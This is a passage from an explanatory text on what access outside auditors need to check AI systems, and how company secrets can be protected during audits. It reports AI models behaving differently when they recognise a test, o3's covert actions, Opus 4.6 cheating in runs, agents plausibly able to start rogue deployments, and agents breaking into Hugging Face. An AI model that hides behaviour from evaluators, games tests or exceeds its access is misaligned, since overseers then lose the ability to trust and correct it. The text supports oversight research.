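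The case for letting the auditee pay is stronger than its critics usually admit. A company that profits from a risky product should pay to have it checked, and taxpayers or charities may not keep funding audits for decades. Auditors also have reputations to lose. Even in Gujarat's corrupted market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned auditors higher fees. They thought reputation might work better in markets with a few large audit firms, but said recent American history showed it was not enough without regulators.

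Most arguments for having the auditee pay are about who should bear the cost, not whether the auditee should also choose the auditor, negotiate the price or decide whether to renew the contract. In Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the amount is fixed and a computer picks the auditor.

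## Deciding how much access the auditor needs

An auditor can be free of the auditee's influence and still reach the wrong conclusion because she saw too little. How much access she needs depends on the claim she is testing. Before asking for access, she should write down the claim and work out what evidence could show it to be false.

Suppose the city says that a person's name has no effect on the fraud program's score. The auditor can test that with paired claims and black-box access. If the city says instead that the program flags immigrants no more often than other people, the auditor needs the city's logs, because the answer depends on who actually applies and what is in their files, which invented claims can't show. If the city says that it checked the program for bias before launch, she needs dated test records and a conversation with whoever ran the tests, and she may not need access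 to the program at all.

Claims about frontier models also differ in how much access an auditor needs to check them. She can use the public product to test whether a chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. To test whether the model *could* help if its safeguards failed, she needs a version without them. She probably also needs permission to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. If the company claims that it isn't running a more dangerous model internally, she can't check that by testing the public one, so she needs computing records and access to staff.

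Claims that a model never does something are the hardest to support, because no number of good outputs can prove them, though a single bad one disproves them. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 requests drawn at random from its real traffic and gets no dangerous answers. She can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 dangerous answers daily. She also learns little about whether people could get a dangerous answer by deliberately searching for a request that works.

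### What each kind of access can establish

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been mainly black-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little access for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should report what access they had because readers can't interpret a result without knowing it. Most later proposals on access start from this paper.

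With *black-box access*, an auditor can show that a fault exists and estimate how often it occurs on a defined set of inputs. She can't reliably rule out rare or hidden failures, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a *backdoor*, for example, might misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase. Black-box tests also can't separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. She can't rely on the model to explain its reasons, either. Casper and his co-authors cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

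With *grey-box access* to output probabilities, the auditor may learn, without sending tens of thousands of requests, that a dangerous answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing. She still won't know what inside the model produces that probability.

*White-box access* allows much stronger attacks. The auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad output, then repeat the calculation until the model produces one. The resulting input is often gibberish that no human tester would have thought of. She can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger through any input. If the model withstands these attacks, that is better evidence of safety than a long list of refusals.

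The same access can sometimes support a claim that a model doesn't do something. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. With outputs alone, she can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably isn't using that information. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that researchers had thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks. White-box access also can't show why the developer built the model as it did.

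The auditor needs *outside-the-box access* to find out why the developer chose one design over another, which documents can show, or where a bias came from, which training data can show. Code and settings save the auditor time, since developers may spend weeks or months finding a configuration that makes fine-tuning work. But documents describe what people intended or recorded, and the system may behave differently.

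*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum for any audit, because they give concrete evidence about the specific system. They let an auditor try situations that have not yet occurred and use the same method on very different kinds of model, and they create fewer risks than deeper access would. This is compatible with Casper's argument that black-box tests are not sufficient. An auditor who reads every document about the fraud program but never runs it has also done an inadequate audit.

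### When a model recognises the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That holds reasonably well for a fraud score, which can't detect that it is being tested, but not for frontier models, some of which can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

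Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the model behaved better when it suspected a test. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have done.

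Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs, visible only in the model's internal activity, 6.5% of the time. Using another method, which translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. None of these rates is settled, because they come from different tools, but they all suggest that an auditor who reads only the written reasoning would miss many cases.

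Evaluation awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones. A black-box test of o3 would still have caught covert actions, though fewer of them. But if a model passes an honesty test with no failures, an auditor who sees only its outputs often can't tell whether it is honest or has recognised the test.

Apollo Research therefore asks for the model's unedited reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to its internal activity as it answers. Some companies can suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it proposes *access parity*, which means that outsiders should get the equivalent of any access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

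Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer. Also, an auditor who suppresses a model's awareness of tests is examining a slightly altered model, and the alteration might change other behaviour too. The evidence for the problem is still good, partly because much of it comes from the companies themselves.

### Model access, information and time

An auditor may have deep access to a model but only a week to use it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time, which people often lump together. It sorts the possibilities into three levels.

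- *AL1* gives evaluators the model's outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards. They also get basic information, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data and what standing instructions the model receives.
- *AL2* adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the responses of safety filters, and a detailed description of the company's own tests. The authors suggest it for models with a significant jump in abilities.
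- *AL3* adds full access to the internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. It might suit a case where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

Papers use labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" differently, so an auditor's contract should list the actual permissions. Charnock and colleagues, for example, classify access to a model version without safeguards as black-box rather than grey-box, because the evaluator still sees only the model's outputs.

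Model access, documentation and time can partly make up for one another. An evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer test runs, which helps if time is short. But extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them. Some gaps can't be filled this way. For example, an evaluator who has the full training data but no access to the model's internals may still miss a backdoor.

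Charnock and his co-authors relate their levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read AL1 as the minimum for companies that sign the code and consider AL2 clearly achievable. They admit that the code can be read in other ways and that they know only what companies have made public about current access.

The code is more specific about time. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. By that measure, the companies' practice fell short of even AL1.

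### Time, computing power and people

Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. A longer evaluation causes delay, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may end up with results for a version that nobody releases.

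*Rate limits*, which cap how many requests a user can send, can keep an auditor from finishing in time even if the company never denies her access. Suppose she wants 3,000 runs of a task that takes the model two hours, and the company lets her run 20 at once. The runs will take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. If she has only a week, she can complete about half of them, which weakens her conclusion about rare failures. Brundage and colleagues include generous rate limits in the minimum access for any audit, and also want auditors to have enough computing power and suitable tools.

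Computing power also affects what a model appears able to do. In a 2025 review of Claude Opus 4, METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone paid for a very elaborate setup, such as running the model 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. An auditor who can afford only one attempt per task might honestly report that the model can't do such tasks, while a wealthy user or a government could find that it can.

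Auditors need access to people as well as machines. An engineer can explain in ten minutes why a test keeps crashing, and a safety manager can say whether staff follow the written release procedure. Interviews are most useful if the auditor chooses whom to interview and speaks to them without their managers, because otherwise she may hear only from the people who wrote the policy.

The timing of the audit matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then a company may have used the model internally for months. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

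### Four levels of assurance

Charnock's levels describe what the company hands over. Brundage and colleagues instead define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion. The costs and dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
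|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; departures from policy; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
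| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent audit teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

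The two dates in 2027 were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The biggest change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for whatever she can't test. At AAL-2 she reproduces a sample of its internal tests, compares its decisions with its written policies, and confirms that the model she examined is the one the public uses. She still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her. She drops that assumption at AAL-4, which is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

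The lower levels of access are a modest expense for any company large enough to fall under the Illinois law, and a small firm with one hiring tool would have far less to examine.

A level of assurance is useful only if the auditor words her conclusion to match it. After an AAL-1 audit, she can report that she found no evidence of a particular ability in three weeks of testing. If the company then says in a press release that "independent experts confirmed that our model is safe", it is making a claim that even AAL-3 might not support.

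These proposals also come from an overlapping group of people. Casper co-wrote all three papers, and staff from METR and Apollo Research contributed to the assurance levels. Their shared conclusion that auditors need more access is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three independent studies would be.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can do with fairly good access. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a report on the *sabotage risk* from its model Claude Opus 4.6. This is the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

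According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They also asked the company more than two dozen questions. They received the report on 11 February and shared a first draft of their review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR revised its review.

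Anthropic had removed four passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing any of them would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better, although it thought the company could release some of the information in one passage. The removed material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Readers can't confirm this, but METR's assurance is more convincing than Anthropic's would be.

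METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this, because the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR had found 19 runs in its own measurements in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

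Another dispute was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident, which is evidence an auditor working before release would not have had.

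METR found the survey problem in a document that Anthropic had published, and the cheating in its own tests. Private access mostly helped METR resolve doubts rather than find problems. For instance, METR had questioned why the model was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but readers of the review don't learn the cause.

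In METR's first review of this kind, private access uncovered a mistake by Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, since such training would make that reasoning poor evidence. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

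METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The review took about ten weeks, yet METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, and it had to take some important facts on trust.

In both reviews, METR examined Anthropic's argument rather than building its own case from scratch, so it was more likely to notice a weak step than a danger Anthropic had never considered. Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 review entirely. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to give the company a say only over redactions.

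In May 2026 METR reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. An auditor who could only read the company's documents could have concluded only that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be very low.

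### Access since early 2026

Companies have given outsiders more access since Brundage and Charnock published their proposals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The main finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people's knowledge. Tests of public chatbots could not have supported that conclusion.

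In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

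OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is more restricted. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how much access it had.

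These arrangements come close to AAL-2 in duration and depth, so the forecast that it would be ready by mid-2026 was not far off. Whether they reach it depends on details such as whether evaluators can reproduce internal tests and interview staff in several departments. AAL-3 is still some way away. It would require auditors to have the authority to examine any system or decision at the company, and to be paid by someone other than the auditee.

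### Should access fit the purpose?

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, favours access that varies with the job. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors only the documents, test results and, sometimes, "controlled model interaction" that their work requires. Someone who repeats a company's tests may need the model and the original procedures, while someone who applies new methods needs more hands-on access. The Forum wants to protect training data and model weights in particular.

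The principle is sound. An auditor who wants to know whether a test took place on a certain date doesn't need the model's weights. Extra access also creates risks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a list of weaknesses in its safeguards would be valuable to criminals. Secure enclaves and clean rooms can reduce these risks, but setting them up takes companies staff time.

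If the company decides the audit's purpose, choosing both the claim to be tested and the access that fits it, the auditor will be well equipped to confirm what the company already believes. Limiting access to the "minimum necessary" also requires knowing beforehand what will be necessary. METR could not have known in advance that Anthropic's first answer about its training was mistaken, and it found out because it could ask a second question.

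Even a narrow purpose, such as repeating a test, may require a lot. According to the Forum's own report, assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, along with substantial time and computing power. The Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult to provide. An assessor who receives less may still call her work a replication when she has only run a similar test and got a similar result.

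Apollo's parity rule is a better default because it makes the company justify withholding anything its own staff used. But under parity alone, a company that tests its models carelessly would have to give outsiders very little access. The rule therefore needs a minimum, and AL1, with its 20 business days, is a reasonable candidate for frontier models. Beyond that minimum, the auditor should be able to request more access as questions arise, and the company should put any refusal in writing.

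If a company denies an auditor some of the access she asks for, she can continue the audit, but her conclusion should change. For example, without a version of the model that has its safeguards removed, she can still report how often the public product refused dangerous requests. She can't report what the model could do without those safeguards, and she should tell readers that she asked for that version and the company didn't provide it.

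## Giving access while protecting secrets

A company that denies an auditor access usually cites confidentiality, often with good reason. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, a court can't recover the copy. A competitor could use training records to build a similar model. Test logs may contain working instructions for a weapon. The city's welfare files contain details of claimants' incomes, illnesses and families.

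A dishonest evaluator could do harm even without access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that one could use a version of the model without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them, because she will remember at one company which training method failed at another. A firm that audited every leading developer would hold secrets from all of them, making it an obvious target for spies. Export controls, which Brundage and colleagues mention, may also bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

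In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and they ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. But an auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. Brundage and his co-authors also point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An AI company can use many of the same precautions, and some newer ones.

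### Contracts, company machines and clean rooms

The simplest precaution is a confidentiality agreement, which specifies what the auditor may see, how she may use and store it, and what she owes if she leaks it. The company can also screen her staff, give each person access only to the files they need, and issue accounts that expire automatically. These precautions do little to limit what she can verify, since she still reads the real documents and tests the real model. But the company still has to trust her, because a small nonprofit could never pay for a stolen frontier model, whatever its contract says. The auditor, in turn, worries that a broad agreement could stop her from reporting embarrassing conclusions. The agreement should cover the secrets themselves and leave her free to publish her findings and warn a regulator.

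If the auditor works on the company's premises or on a monitored, company-issued laptop, the documents never have to leave the company's control. MINT Research reports that three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. METR published their findings. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose during training, so even good on-site access didn't help with that question.

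When an auditor works on-site, the monitoring that protects the company from theft also lets it see which files she opened and which tests she ran. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests. If the auditor can't take copies away, she may also be unable to show later what she saw. One solution is for the company to keep the file while she takes away its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. In a dispute, a court could check whether the stored file still produces the same code.

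The next two methods come from mergers. A *clean room* is an isolated environment, physical or digital, for analysing sensitive information. A *clean team* is a group of people who may see that information but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict of interest. For example, two merging competitors can let a clean team compare their prices without showing them to either company's sales managers. In an AI audit, someone who had studied one developer's training methods would stay off audits of its rivals for a time. That deals with the know-how problem better than a promise of secrecy, but it leaves fewer specialists available when they are already scarce.

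A stricter kind of clean room keeps the data hidden even from the researchers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 study of the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put real data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data in the same format. The researchers used the mock data to write their code and explained what it would measure. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers learned that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

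This would suit the welfare audit well. The city could run the auditor's code on its claims and give her only the rate at which the program flagged each group. Very small groups would need extra care, because the rate for a group of one reveals whether the program flagged that person. The auditor would still have to trust that the city had loaded all the real claims, and the city could refuse to run her code if it expected embarrassing results.

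An audit firm can also split its team, so that one group examines the model, another the security arrangements and a third the training data. A single dishonest or careless auditor can then leak only part of the picture, but nobody may notice a danger that arises from two parts together. A lead auditor can combine the groups' conclusions but must rely on work she can't fully check. For material too sensitive to share with anyone, Brundage and his co-authors suggest letting an AI system summarise or analyse it. The auditor would then need evidence that the system hadn't missed or softened an important passage, which is hard to get without reading the original.

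### How a secure enclave works

Auditors have secrets too, mainly their test questions, which can end up in a developer's training data even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. If an evaluator uses the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives the questions in readable form. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), contracts and no-log systems have long protected outsiders' questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that these protections work.

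A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that exists only while the enclave is running. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a hash of the software running inside, signed with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for genuine chips, so an outsider can check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the software she expects.

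The hash helps her only if she knows which software it stands for. Ideally the software is open source and has *reproducible builds*, meaning that anyone who builds the program from its source code gets an identical copy with the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. The lowest layer, the chip's firmware, is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker and trust that it won't collude with the cloud company that runs the machine.

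The enclave described so far protects one user from the cloud company. In a *double-blind evaluation*, two users share it, and each brings code that the other isn't allowed to read in full. The evaluator fears that hidden code will copy her questions, and the developer fears that it will copy the model's weights. Trask and his co-authors propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list contains basic steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. Each side can then approve code that it hasn't fully read.

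### The Gemini pilot

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that manages these exchanges. In 2024, OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial involved no real secrets, and Anthropic could read the institute's test code.

In the summer of 2026 OpenMined, Google DeepMind and AVERI, the organisation that Brundage heads, tried it with real secrets. They used the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

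1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers her questions and test code, and they agree to proceed.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Each obtains the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If their programs must fit closely together, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the questions.
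5. Each uploads its code, with any redactions, and its secret material.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code, with confirmation that the redacted parts use only the listed operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they chose, or to both.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with one Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor that encrypts memory. It held Google's weights, Google's software for running Gemini, and the AILuminate questions, which no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. It then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research, and nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety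 Institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The technical report describes where the pilot fell short of the design. Gemini depended on some proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or have it checked against the list. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

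These gaps are more serious together. An enclave is meant to protect its users even from a dishonest cloud company, as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip maker. But Google was both the cloud company and the auditee, and AVERI had to trust Google's hidden code and its check of the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google copied the questions, but AVERI partly had to take its word for that. Repeating the audit on another company's cloud would be a better test, and would also show whether Google trusts an enclave to protect its own weights.

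The scale was also modest, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family Google had released the year before and fit on a single chip. A larger model would need many linked enclaves, which the team plans to try next. By Nvidia's measurements, the encryption reduces computing speed by less than 5%. The slow part is now negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and most of the others work for the pilot's other partners. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding and support from Google. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. The pilot is good evidence that such an evaluation can be done, but people with less at stake should examine how secure it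 was.

Even a perfect enclave would not show that the weights loaded into it were the ones the public uses. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues prototyped a system that would let users verify that the model they are using meets an audit's requirements.

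AVERI's test was also black-box. Enclaves could support deeper access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design for grey-box tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. But an auditor using an enclave gets only the results of code that both sides approved beforehand. If a result surprises her, she needs approval to run more code, and the developer can refuse.

Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. This claim was too strong in early 2025, when the only enclave trial with a frontier developer had used GPT-2, and it is still somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. But they are right that better technology doesn't oblige anyone to cooperate. In every use of OpenMined's system they knew of, the owner could veto any question, so they suggest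 legislation for important research that owners would rather decline.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A *zero-knowledge proof* does not depend on trusted hardware. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything except that the statement is true. To use one in an audit, the company first publishes a *commitment* to its model:

c = H(W, r)

In the formula c = H(W, r), W stands for the weights, r is a secret random number and H is a hash function. The value c reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the company can't later switch to different weights and still match c. The auditor then sends an input x. The company returns the output y, with a proof that it knows a W and an r that produce c, and that a model with weights W turns x into y. The auditor can check the proof without seeing W.

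If the city committed to its fraud program in this way, the auditor could send 1,000 pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name and verify that the same program scored them all, so the city could not secretly switch to a fairer program halfway through. She would still have to trust that the city uses the committed program on real claimants, unless it issued a proof with every decision. This kind of proof also doesn't hide her test claims from the city, as an enclave could. It shows only that the calculation was done correctly, so it doesn't help if she chose a poor test.

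The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. Proofs are therefore much more realistic for a simple fraud-scoring model than for a frontier model.

### The RUSI taskforce

Companies and evaluators also need to decide which precautions a particular audit requires. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, assembled a taskforce of evaluators, AI developers and security specialists for this purpose. Its report, published by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report rates how much each kind of access to a closed model contributes to various security risks.

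| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Bypassing of safeguards |
| Internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Internals, to change | Tampering; bypassing of safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that outlasts the audit |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities elsewhere; accidental exposure |
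| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools | Access that outlasts the audit |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the audit |

Many of the high ratings concern mundane failures, such as badly configured storage or an account left open. A company can prevent much of this with expiring passwords, hardware keys and a checklist for the auditor's last day, so these risks are a weak reason to refuse access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, and the taskforce suggests confining fine-tuning to an isolated environment.

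The taskforce recommends that developers, evaluators and governments adopt common terms, possibly Charnock's, for levels of access and specify which level each evaluation needs. Evaluators should request only the access their task requires, and developers should build environments that make it hard to extract more. Both sides should work out in advance how to handle a security breach or the discovery of a dangerous ability. They should then collect data on what goes wrong and revise the ratings.

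That last recommendation matters because the ratings are largely expert judgement. The report describes them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. It also focuses more on protecting developers than on informing anyone else. One proposed contract term would require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, but none of the listed controls expressly requires anyone to tell a regulator.

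### Testing a claim of secrecy

When a company withholds something as secret, the auditor should ask whether it bears on one of her criteria and, if so, whether a less revealing form would do. Suppose the developer of the fraud program won't show her its source code. If the criterion is how often the program flags immigrants, she can measure that without the code, at least until she has to explain a disparity. The city's logs do bear on that criterion, but the city can protect claimants' privacy by running her analysis script on the logs and giving her only the totals.

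How much access an auditor needs can depend on the criterion. Dated records with the dangerous details removed are enough to confirm that a frontier developer tested whether its model would help with biological weapons, as it had promised. To judge whether the test was good, someone on the auditor's team has to read the questions, perhaps in a locked room at the company.

The auditor doesn't know what the company is withholding. She can ask for a list of the withheld items with the date, author, subject and reason for each, as parties to American lawsuits provide for privileged documents. If they still disagree about an item, a vetted outsider can read it and decide. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid, independent mediation for such disputes, and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason. So if the city won't release its logs or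 run her code on them, she should report that it refused both, rather than just that the data were unavailable, and count the refusal against its claim that the program treats immigrants fairly.

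## Checking that the evidence is complete

Even an auditor with good access mostly sees what someone at the company collected for her. That person may leave things out to hide them or by mistake, and the evidence she receives looks the same either way.

### The missing half of Facebook's users

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new research partnership, Social Science One. King and Persily, who led it, announced one of the largest social science datasets ever built. It held more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million web links shared publicly on Facebook and the kinds of people who viewed and shared them.

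Researchers had used Facebook's data for about two years when they learned, in September 2021, that the US figures left out roughly half of the company's US users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that these figures covered only people who had engaged with enough political pages to make their leanings clear. Facebook told the researchers that its data on other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

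Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the gap when the researchers' data didn't match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised on a call with researchers. One of them, Megan Squire, said that 47 people were on the call, that all their projects were at risk and that some were "completely destroyed".

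Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had presented *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (2021) two weeks earlier. They had listed many limits of the data, such as the absence of links with fewer than about 100 public shares, but they didn't know then that their results described only half of US users. They later added a note saying so. Their agreement with Facebook had them work on its servers without downloading a copy, so they couldn't verify how the dataset had changed over time.

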